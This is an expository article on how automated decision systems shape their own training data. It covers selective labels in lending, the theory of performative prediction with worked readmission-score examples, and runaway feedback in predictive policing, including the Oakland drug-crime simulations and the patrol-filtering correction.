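# Where to intervene when an automated decision system shapes its own training data

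## How a decision loop closes and where it can be interrupted

Banks, courts, hospitals and online platforms use statistical models to predict something about a person, and then act on the prediction. The action can affect the recorded data used to train the next model, creating a decision loop. A lender that turns an applicant away never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. A police force that sends a patrol to one street records the crimes its officers find there.

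Systems that can form such loops are widespread. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 estimate that over 60 per cent of the US population lives in jurisdictions where courts use risk assessment tools. They argue that a prediction used this way amounts to a policy intervention, and that researchers should evaluate it by its effect on decisions and outcomes as well as by its accuracy. Decision loops differ from model collapse, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a loss of diversity when successive models train on material that earlier models generated. In model collapse, outputs become training data without any action on the world in between.

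### One loan application

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. An applicant's file holds measured features x; Monedo had 2,409 for each application. A model f turns these features into a prediction ŷ = f(x), here the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender's decision d is to grant the loan (d = 1) if ŷ is at least a threshold t, and to refuse it (d = 0) otherwise.

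Then some months pass. Eventually there is an outcome y, with y = 1 for repayment and y = 0 for default. Monedo counted a loan as bad once the customer had been behind for at least three consecutive months. The pair (x, y) joins the training set (X, Y), the lender fits a new f to the enlarged set, and the next applicant gets a score from the new model. (The threshold rule describes full automation. Where a judge or a caseworker has the last word, d also depends on whatever that person knows and on whether they pay attention to the score.)

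A refusal (d = 0) produces no loan, so there is no outcome y and no pair to add to the training data. Outcomes that are visible only for cases decided one way are called selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives two other examples: courts observe reoffending before trial only among defendants they release, and past diagnostic decisions can hide a patient's true condition.

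Among the loans that Monedo's ordinary process accepted, 39 per cent went bad. The company also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66 per cent of those went bad. Selection by the model can explain only part of this gap. Monedo accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047, and even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the rate over both groups together would be only about 58 per cent. The random sample must differ in some further way, perhaps in when Monedo drew it, so the comparison shows the direction of the distortion but not its exact size.

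Repeating the loop does not by itself fill gaps in the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of scoring, accepting, observing and retraining. No accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one feature, although the applicant population peaked inside that range. Any predictions for people in that range are extrapolations, and as long as they fall below the acceptance threshold, later rounds will produce no outcomes to test them against.

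The problem is worse when a refusal depends on something outside x. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over a debt, whom a lender may reject by hand despite a good score. If the features don't include the judgment, accepted applicants are a poor guide to rejected ones with the same x, because the accepted applicants passed a check that the data doesn't record.

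### Five routes back into the system

Selective labels are one of several routes from d to the next model. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) drew the process as a block diagram, a tool from dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of systems that change over time). They asked which blocks the decision can alter and distinguished five loops.

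- In a sampling loop, the decision changes who turns up next. Voice assistants work less well for non-native speakers, some of whom stop using them, and the next model then has even fewer of their recordings to train on. Lending has its own version: *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a market in which higher interest rates drive away mostly the lower-risk borrowers. That is an assumption of the simulation, though a plausible one.
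- In an individual loop, the person changes. A news recommender that keeps showing a reader one side of a political issue can shift the reader's opinion.
- A feature loop changes the measurement x, whether or not it changes the person. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score. Someone who opens several credit lines to look better on paper also changes x, with no gain in ability to repay.
- In an outcome loop, the decision changes y before anyone records it. A lender that sees a high risk may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, and the rate makes default more likely.
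- A model loop runs through the training data: d determines which pairs (x, y) get in. An employer's hiring model, for instance, trains on the job performance of the people the employer hired.

A single lender can have all five loops at once, and fixing one may leave the others running. Suppose a hospital scores every discharged patient for the risk of readmission and later records whether each one came back. Under Pagan and colleagues' definition, this system has no model loop. The training set grows and the model changes with it, but each patient's features and outcome are added whatever the decision was, so the decision doesn't affect who is in the data. They call this an open-loop system with memory.

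The hospital's data can still be misleading. If nurses follow up with the high-risk patients and the follow-up works, y differs from what it would have been otherwise, and retraining carries that difference into the next model. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels, where the outcome is not observed, from intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome. Complete records fix only the selective labels problem.

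A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-negating prediction makes it less likely. Both are examples of performative prediction, a term Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use in *Performative Prediction* for predictions that change the distribution of the data they are about. The hospital's readmission score is self-negating when follow-up prevents the readmission. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a self-fulfilling mortality score that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient, who then dies. Retraining on such deaths makes the next model overestimate the risk for similar patients, while retraining on prevented readmissions makes it underestimate the risk for patients who may get no follow-up.

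For the loan at a raised interest rate, the model's error can change direction after retraining. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the model in use will underestimate default because its estimate didn't account for the interest rate it would lead to. The data used for retraining then include the extra defaults. Unless the lender includes the interest rate in the prediction, a possible fix the survey suggests, the new model will attribute those defaults to the applicants' features and overestimate the risk that similar people would pose at the ordinary rate.

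Feedback can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups and tracked the share of relevant recommendations each user had clicked on. The two groups had the same average interest in the item, but the recorded share started about 0.2 too low for one group, on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks on recommendations updated the share, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. This result depends on new clicks measuring interest accurately. If they had carried the old error, the loop could not have corrected it.

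Their other simulations had worse outcomes. With a sampling loop, in which users without a recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble the existing users, one group shrank from 504 people to 89 within 10,000 steps and then stayed near that level. A loop can therefore settle in a good or bad state, as well as produce runaway feedback, where each round drives decisions further from the true state of the world. With a model loop, prediction errors disappeared quickly for the group that received most of the recommendations and slowly for the other. The neglected group's errors disappeared only because noise in x occasionally pushed one of its members over the threshold, which let the system observe a response it would otherwise have missed.

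### Seven points along the loop

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) sorts the usual technical remedies for unfairness into changes to the training data, the learning algorithm and the decision rule. These categories leave out much of what happens between one loan and the training of the next model. Tracing a loan application through the whole loop gives seven intervention points, where someone can change, stop or review the process.

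1. The decision. The lender can move the threshold, pass borderline cases to a loan officer, or grant some loans that the model would refuse in order to see how they turn out, which is called exploration. A reviewer at this point has one file, with x, ŷ and d. There is no y yet, and nothing in the file shows how the case will affect the next model.
2. The recording of the outcome. Someone has to settle what counts as y, and after how long. A lender could record a default after one missed month instead of three. A reviewer can compare the record with the event it stands for. Pagan and colleagues give the example of arrests, a poor measure of crime where some groups are much more likely than others to face arrest for the same offence.
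3. The admission of data to the training set. The organisation can exclude or reweight records that earlier decisions have shaped, or draw on a holdout set, people whose treatment the model is not allowed to influence. A reviewer can set the training data beside the full list of applicants and see who is missing.
4. The training objective. Developers choose the quantity that training is to minimise or maximise. Baumann recounts the case of a healthcare algorithm for finding patients with high needs, which used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need and so directed support away from Black patients. A reviewer can spot a choice like that in the specification, before any training, although measuring its effect takes data.
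5. The retraining schedule. The organisation can retrain less often, or only once enough outcomes are in. Under Monedo's definition a loan needs at least three months to go bad, so a lender that retrained every month would have recent loans on file that could not yet count as defaults. A reviewer can line up successive versions and check whether approvals are drifting.
6. The release. A retrained model does not have to replace the old one. A reviewer can examine its behaviour on test cases before it affects a single applicant, but a lot depends on where the test cases come from. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that tests on previously accepted applicants overstate performance. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same problem for recommenders, where users give feedback only on the items they were shown.
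7. Monitoring after release. The operator can restrict the model or return to an earlier one, a step known as rollback. A reviewer now has real applicants, real approval rates and, after a delay, real defaults. People who have left are harder to notice: the non-native speakers who gave up on a voice assistant send no more recordings.

The point of intervention matters because a later step in the loop cannot recover information that an earlier one failed to collect. No training objective can reveal whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a release test built from accepted loans is missing the same outcomes as the training set. The drawback of intervening early is that it affects people directly. Exploration at the decision step means lending to applicants the model expects to default, while a change to the retraining schedule affects nobody until a new model goes into use.

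### What to ask of each case

The best point to intervene depends partly on the length of the cycle. A small loan takes months to produce an outcome, while a recommendation can produce a click immediately. A fast cycle provides evidence sooner, but it also allows more rounds of distortion before anyone has examined the first.

Interrupting the loop can harm the institution or the people it makes decisions about. When a lender approves applicants at random, it loses money on the defaults, and some borrowers end up with debts they cannot repay. A holdout set in medicine may harm patients who go without an intervention that the model would have recommended. Fybish and Susnjak treat this as an ethical problem for the hospital to settle before it collects any data.

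Where to intervene also depends on what a reviewer can detect at each point. A loan officer who reads one file may catch a wrong income figure, but couldn't tell that lower-risk borrowers had stopped applying, no matter how many files they read individually. A comparison of this year's applicants with last year's might show the change.

Correcting a decision system may not undo the harm it caused. A lender can reconsider a refused application, delete the bad record and retrain the model, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. A better model cannot help the patient who died after doctors withdrew treatment based on a mortality score.

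## What repeated retraining does in theory

When data drift away from a model, organisations usually retrain it on newer records and deploy the new version. If the model caused the drift, the new version will cause more drift. The theory of performative prediction addresses whether repeated retraining settles on a model that further retraining leaves unchanged, swings permanently between models, or produces runaway feedback.

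Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases z = (x, y) come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use, where θ stands for the model's parameters. D(θ) describes the features and outcomes that appear once people act on that model's predictions. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case, and its average over the data that the model itself gives rise to is the performative risk:

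PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Retraining, in the idealised form known as repeated risk minimisation, picks whichever model would have done best on the data that the previous model produced:

θₙ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₙ)

A performatively stable model is one that this step returns unchanged, because it already has the lowest risk on the data its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, the risk measured when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that stability is much easier to check, because a developer only has to retrain once and see whether the model changes. Checking optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

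### A readmission score over several rounds

Suppose a hospital gives one score s to a group of similar patients, as an estimate of their risk of readmission. Without any follow-up, 60 per cent of them would come back. Nurses do more follow-up the higher the score, and this lowers the risk by k times s, so the hospital observes a readmission rate of 0.6 − ks. Refitting under squared error sets the new score equal to the observed rate:

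sₙ₊₁ = 0.6 − k × sₙ

The first model learns from records that predate the follow-up programme, so its score is 0.6.

| Score in use | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1, each refit averaged with the old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Long run | 0.4 | alternates | 0.3 |

With k = 0.5, the score lands alternately above and below 0.4, and its distance from 0.4 halves with each round. It settles there because a score of 0.4 leads to a readmission rate of 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. With k = 1, the score never settles. A score of 0.6 prevents every readmission, so the next model predicts none, the nurses stop calling, and 60 per cent of the patients return, which returns the score to 0.6. Averaging the refitted score with the old one stops the swing in one round, at 0.3.

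At the stable score, the hospital predicts 40 per cent and observes 40 per cent, so an audit that compares predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. But 0.4 is the risk for patients who get the follow-up that a score of 0.4 triggers. If a manager mistakes it for their risk without follow-up and cancels the programme, the rate will go back up to 60 per cent.

Retraining has also made things worse for the patients. The original score of 0.6 was a bad forecast, since only 30 per cent of them came back, but it led to more follow-up than the accurate score does. To recover the 0.6, the hospital needs data on untreated patients, for instance from a holdout set.

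### The conditions for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges under three conditions, each with a number attached.

- Sensitivity (ε): similar models lead to similar data. The distance between two induced distributions is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, counted as probability moved times distance.
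- Smoothness (β): the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts θ, changes gradually. A small change in a data point or in the parameters alters it by at most β times as much.
- Strong convexity (γ): as a function of θ, the loss curves upwards everywhere, at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature γ. It then has a single minimum, and a slight tilt moves that minimum only slightly.

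If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

The argument compares two models before and after one round of retraining. Suppose their parameters start a distance of 1 apart. By sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most ε. By smoothness, this difference changes the gradient of the average loss by at most εβ, and by strong convexity, a change of that size moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. So after retraining, the two models are at most ρ = εβ/γ apart. If ρ is below 1, every round brings them closer, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged. In the hospital example, ρ equals k, which is why the score settles when k = 0.5 and swings when k = 1.

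Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold, as Perdomo and colleagues showed by constructing examples. If the loss is convex but has no curvature, for instance, the best parameter can jump between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. Requiring strong convexity in the parameters also excludes most neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, since people react to the score and two networks with very different parameters can give the same scores.

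Sensitivity is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Suppose the hospital treats everyone with a score of at least 0.5, treatment always works, and untreated patients always return. Any score of at least 0.5 then leads to no readmission, and any lower score leads to certain readmission, so no score is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps in outcomes are common wherever people act on a threshold. They cite Wisconsin public schools, where the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff for extra help. The argument is probably too broad for a whole population. If scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few people across the cutoff, so the data as a whole change only a little. The jump is a serious obstacle when many people have nearly the same score.

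To apply the theorem, a developer also has to know ε, and the original paper gives little guidance on finding it. Its simulation started from a real credit dataset, but the researchers programmed the applicants' reactions and set ε themselves, so the results illustrate the mathematics without showing how strongly real borrowers respond.

Convergence matters less if the stable model predicts badly. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, with strong convexity and a loss that doesn't change too fast with the data, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε/γ, so they are close when feedback is weak. Without such conditions they can be far apart, and Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work that constructs cases where the stable model has the highest possible performative risk.

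Even the optimal model is optimal only for prediction. In the hospital example with k = 0.5, squared error is lowest at a score of 0.425, slightly above the 38.75 per cent of patients who then return. Overstating the risk lowers the error because the extra follow-up pushes the readmission rate further from one half, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. With a self-fulfilling score, by contrast, an institution can reduce its prediction error by making a bad outcome more certain.

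### Smaller steps and longer waits

When an organisation sets its retraining schedule, it can adjust how far each new version moves from the old one and how long to wait between versions.

Averaging a refit with the old score changes the score less than a full refit does. In the hospital example, it is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters a little at a time, with a step size of one half. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such steps also converge, but under a stricter condition than full retraining requires. For these numbers their theorem covers only k below about 0.29, although the averaged score still settles at k = 1. Guarantees of this type give conditions that are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so retraining may also converge somewhat outside them.

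This damping works because the hospital's score overcorrects, but it does not stop runaway feedback. Suppose a mortality score is self-fulfilling, and a score of s leads to an observed death rate of 0.1 + 1.2s. Starting from 0.1, which would be correct if nobody acted on the score, successive refits give 0.22, 0.36 and 0.54. With equal averaging, the score takes six rounds instead of three to pass one half, and it keeps climbing. The extra rounds give a reviewer more time to notice the problem, which may be worth a lot, but someone still has to intervene.

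Smaller steps slow the score's response when the world changes for reasons other than the system's own decisions. If a new illness raises the untreated risk, an averaged score moves only halfway toward the new estimate in each round.

In greedy deployment, the developer releases the model after every update, while in lazy deployment the developer makes many updates on data from the current model before releasing a new one. Waiting yields more cases from the same D(θ), so chance has less effect on the next version. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features, and it only ensures that the model reaches a neighbourhood of the stable point.

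More data of the same kind won't fix an overcorrection, though. With k = 1, a hospital that retrains once a year alternates between 0.6 and 0 just like one that retrains every month, and its patients spend a whole year under each bad score. By contrast, a five-hour cycle like that of Cursor's coding agent leaves almost no time to observe outcomes that develop slowly.

A developer can also retrain on data from earlier rounds along with the latest. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that this can converge faster and for a wider class of problems. The hospital example shows why it might help. With k = 1, training on the pooled records of all rounds brings the score to 0.3 at the second version and keeps it there, because pooling averages the old records with the new ones. But with k = 0.5, pooling gets closer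 to 0.4 than training on the latest round alone only at first, and falls behind from the sixth version on, since each new round makes up a smaller share of the pool.

### What happens when feedback is strong

The 2020 theorem offers no guarantee when ρ is above 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that just above that threshold, finding a single model that is even approximately stable is PPAD-complete. In general, this is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and nobody knows an efficient method for doing so. The problem remains this hard even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. This is a worst-case result about models with many parameters, and the difficulty does not arise for a single score like the hospital's.

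Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by changing what counts as a solution. They let the institution keep a collection of models and pick one at random for each person. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that if the models are chosen by a no-regret algorithm, a learning procedure whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then an equal mixture of all the models deployed becomes stable. The theorem places no condition on how the data change in response to the models.

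The proof uses a no-regret guarantee, which holds even when an adversary picks the losses after seeing the model. In each round, the algorithm receives cases that its current model helped to produce, but a population that reacts to the model is no worse than such an adversary. The remaining difference, between the sampled cases and their expected values, averages out to zero.

Gradient descent qualifies, and so does retraining on the full history with a strongly convex loss, but retraining on the latest batch alone does not. With k = 1, the hospital alternates between scores of 0.6 and 0, which amounts to an equal mixture of the two. This mixture isn't stable, because its average squared error is 0.48, while a constant score of 0.3 would have had an error of 0.21 on the same patients.

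A stable mixture of models gives the institution less than a single stable model would. Two patients with identical files can receive different scores because of a random draw, which a hospital might find hard to defend. Stability still means only that retraining would not improve performance on the data at hand, so a stable mixture can understate untreated risk just as a stable score does.

The number of deployments may be the practical limit. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a convex loss, their procedure needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε now stands for the permitted shortfall from stability. With ten parameters and a shortfall of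 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Gradient descent under the earlier theorem would need something like 10,000. Farina and Perdomo also proved that when the permitted shortfall is small, no method can use far fewer deployments in the worst case.

The formula gives a manageable number of releases for a small scoring model, but millions for a network with a million parameters. When ρ is at most 1, the institution can also skip the random draw and use the average of the mixture's parameters, which is itself a stable model. This works even in the hospital's case with k = 1, where ρ is exactly 1 and plain retraining fails. The stable score there is 0.3.

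Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining can still learn when the model's own influence dominates. He assumes that the average outcome for a person with features x is αf*(x) + βh(x). Here h is the model in use, f* is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and β is now the strength of the feedback. He then adds a penalty of size δ on large predictions to the squared error. Each refit becomes

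fₙ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₙ) / (1 + δ)

and the sequence converges whenever the size of β is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore controls any amount of feedback, including the self-fulfilling kind that averaging could not stop. For the mortality score above, a penalty of 2.4 makes the score settle at about 0.045.

That figure is far too low, as the death rate at that score is about 15 per cent. Hardt claims that retraining shrinks or stretches all predictions by the same factor, so people or items keep the order that the stable signal gives them. If the organisation needs only a ranking, it can rescale the model to a fixed size after every round instead of adding a penalty. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90 per cent on the display ranking and 10 per cent on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still finds the order of quality, but slowly. His bound on the remaining error shrinks by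 a tenth per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

The order stays the same only if feedback is equally strong for everyone. Suppose one group of patients has an untreated risk of 0.6 and k = 0.9, and another has an untreated risk of 0.4 and k = 0.2. Their stable scores are about 0.32 and 0.33. The group with the higher untreated risk now ranks lower because follow-up helps it more. Hardt's extension to uneven feedback allows for this, since each person's prediction settles at its own multiple of the signal.

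He also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. Selective labels break this assumption when a lender refuses a whole class of applicants.

Under the same assumptions, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out the strength of the feedback. With k = 0.5, the hospital's first three scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.45. The score fell by 0.3 and the observed rate then rose by 0.15, so each point of score removes half a point of risk. Extending that line to a score of zero gives the untreated risk, 0.6, without leaving anyone untreated. The method works only if the response is a straight line that stays the same from round to round, and noise in the observed rates would affect the answer. The score must also still be changing, because once it settles at 0.4, every round produces the same point, and a single point isn't enough to determine the line.

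### Populations that remember

The basic model assumes that a given θ always produces the same data, regardless of when it is used or what came before it. If so, rolling back to an old model would also bring back the old data. But people who gave up on a voice assistant may not return when the company restores an earlier version, and a borrower who defaulted at a high interest rate carries the default into every later application.

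Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced a version with memory in 2022. As Farina and Perdomo describe it, the data at each round are a blend of the previous round's data and the response to the current model:

Dₙ = (1 − a) × Dₙ₋₁ + a × D(θₙ)

If the hospital's readmission rate moves only halfway towards its new level each round (a = 0.5) and k = 1, the score goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and stays there, as it did with averaging. Here the damping comes from the population's slow response.

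This changes the advice on waiting. If the hospital lets the readmission rate settle fully before each retraining, it removes the damping, and the earlier alternation between 0.6 and 0 returns. Retraining quickly is also risky here because the latest records mostly reflect earlier models, so a harmful model can look harmless for several rounds.

Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to data that can depend in any way on the entire history of models. The result guarantees that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arose. But a different model would have led to a different history, and the theorem does not compare the two. A music service therefore can't use it to determine whether its listeners would have developed other tastes under another recommender.

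*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies the case where a share α of the data comes from an outside source that the model does not affect. Retraining then tolerates feedback up to 1/(1 − α) times as strong as before. If half of the hospital's patients go home to a region where nobody acts on the score, the observed rate with k = 1 becomes 0.6 − 0.5s, and the score settles at 0.4 instead of alternating. But the outside source can drift, and the stable model then drifts with it. The paper's bound on accumulated excess loss grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data copes with slow change but does badly when change is fast and erratic.

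Most of this theory concerns entire populations, but developers usually train on a sample and then release the model more widely. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong in the move from sample to population. In its worst case, people in the sample react in ways that confirm the predictions, while the wider population reacts in ways that defeat them. The model then looks better with each retraining on the sample but fails on release.

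One illustration of these bounds uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017, more than 60 million rows before processing. Job centres predict who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time and offer those people scarce places in training programmes, so the prediction is self-negating if the training works. The example concerns what an agency that tests a model in Bavaria can conclude about Germany as a whole. As the job centres assign more people to training, the bound on the gap between the model's error in the sample and in the population gets looser.

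The limit is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual error may be much smaller. Still, the more the agency's predictions help people find work, the less assurance it can get from the resulting records about how the model will perform elsewhere.

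## Predictive policing and the filtering of discovered crimes

When a police force plans its patrols from a crime forecast, those patrols can affect the next day's forecast, because that forecast uses the crimes officers record. The best-documented system of this kind is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011.

PredPol's method comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, used it to forecast the rate of crime in each small area r at time t:

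λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + the sum of θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over the area's earlier crimes, at times tᵢ

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at the rate ω. The formula has no term for race or income. It also has none for the number of officers in the area, so a street with more patrols can appear to have more crime.

### Drug crime in Oakland

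Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what this method would do with police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey measures drug use independently of the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

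They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although both groups used drugs at about the same rate according to the survey. This part of the study included no feedback, and the forecasts reproduced a distortion already in the records.

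To add the feedback loop to their simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and they added the extra crimes to the following days' data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than it had without them. Because the 20 per cent is an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not how fast it would really happen.

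One objection was that people don't always use drugs where they live, so the survey estimates may put drug crime in the wrong squares. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the research organisation Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues. She also noted that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates, which seems right because the extra 20 per cent would distort even a perfect record.

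### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a much simpler model to explain why such loops occur. They distinguish discovered crimes, which officers find on patrol, from reported crimes, which residents bring to the police. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the mix of colours represents the current estimate of where crime happens. Each day has three steps.

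1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λA in area A, or λB in area B. These are the true crime rates.
3. Put the ball back, and if the officer found a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so two areas with the same crime rate should each get half. Instead, the long-run split is random and follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black balls, area A's long-run share will almost certainly be within a few percentage points of its starting share of 62 per cent. A long starting record therefore largely determines the split, and the data from later patrols never show that the two areas have the same crime rate.

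Unequal rates produce runaway feedback. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. The correct share for B is 11/21, or 52.4 per cent. When the urn is evenly split, B receives 52.4 per cent of the new balls on average, which raises its share of the urn and brings it more visits. Once B's share of the urn reaches 52.4 per cent, it receives 54.8 per cent of the new balls on average. B's share of the new balls exceeds its share of the urn at every split short of 100 per cent, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

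The long run can be extremely long, though. A rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that the number of balls for A would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before an even split became 90/10 at these rates. As old records accumulate in the urn, each new crime changes the split less. PredPol trains on a limited window of recent data, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which every ball has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Removing balls keeps the urn small, so the split can change much faster.

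Reported crimes slow the process because they arrive from both areas, wherever the officer happens to be. Let discovered crimes have weight w and reported crimes weight v, with w + v = 1, and suppose that residents also report crime at its true rate. Then A's long-run share of patrols, x, is the solution between 0 and 1 of

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + vλA = 0

where Δ = w(λB − λA) and R = v(λA + λB). With equal weights and rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B ends up with 53.6 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4, a small error. With rates of 10 and 30 per cent, it gets 82 per cent instead of 75. Ensign and colleagues note that this is awkward for forecasting, since a police force has most use for a forecast when crime rates differ.

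### Dropping discovered crimes

The correction filters discovered crimes before they enter the training set. The police drop each one with a probability equal to the share of patrols that its area receives. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new ball only if its colour differs from the second ball's.

Suppose area A gets 90 per cent of the patrols and area B gets 10 per cent, and an officer in either area finds a crime on one visit in ten. Over 1,000 days, at one visit a day, the officer finds 90 crimes in 900 visits to A and 10 crimes in 100 visits to B. The raw record makes A look nine times as dangerous as B. The filter drops 90 per cent of the crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B, which leaves 9 from each.

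The same thing happens with any split. If A receives a share p of the patrols, the expected number of crimes that enter the record each day is p × λA × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × λB × p for B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so their ratio is λA to λB.

The filter is a random version of inverse propensity weighting, since it keeps crimes from A and B at rates in a 1 to 9 ratio, the inverse of their patrol shares. Weighting would use all 100 records, while the filter discards 82 of them. But a police force can apply the filter to the data it feeds into a commercial product without access to the product's code. If the record also includes reported crimes, the filter applies only to discovered crimes, and reports from the area without a patrol that day get extra weight.

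Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data to test the correction on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents and a third picked at random. They set the starting number of balls from past incidents and the true daily rates from the survey estimates.

| Area | Starting balls | Estimated drug crimes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
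| Random | 7 | 2.36 |

If patrols followed the estimated rates, the busiest area would get 56.7 per cent of them when paired with the second busiest, and 61.0 per cent when paired with the random area. The second pair is a hard test, because the random area starts with about 1 per cent of the balls despite having 39 per cent of the drug crime.

The researchers ran each urn simulation 1,000 times over 1,000 days, with each ball having a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. For PredPol, they simulated one year 300 times. Each day they trained the model on the previous 180 days and chose between the two areas at random, with probabilities weighted by the forecasts.

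| Simulation | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Urn, discovered crimes only | All patrols go to the busiest area | Close to 56.7% and 61.0% |
| Urn, discovered and reported crimes weighted equally | Too many patrols in the busiest area; the formula gives about 60% and 66% | Close to the correct shares |
| PredPol, discovered crimes only | Large differences between runs, and no convergence to the correct shares | Fluctuates around the correct shares |
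| PredPol, discovered and reported crimes | Still prone to runaway feedback | Appears to converge to the correct shares |

PredPol's forecasts remained noisy even with the filter, so a department could still get a misleading forecast on any particular day.

The weighted coin matters because it sends some patrols to areas with lower forecasts. The correction relies on this kind of exploration, since an area that never gets a patrol has no discoveries to filter or weight. A real PredPol map lists the places with the highest forecasts, and officers don't toss a coin to decide whether to visit somewhere else.

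The rule as stated also works only for two areas. Ensign and colleagues expected their solution to generalise, with some technical difficulty because the probabilities are small, but the dropping rule would have to change. With 100 areas that each receive about 1 per cent of the patrols, the current rule would drop about 1 per cent of the discoveries and correct almost nothing. If half of those areas had a crime rate of 10 per cent and half had 11 per cent, all the patrols would still end up in the areas with the higher rate.

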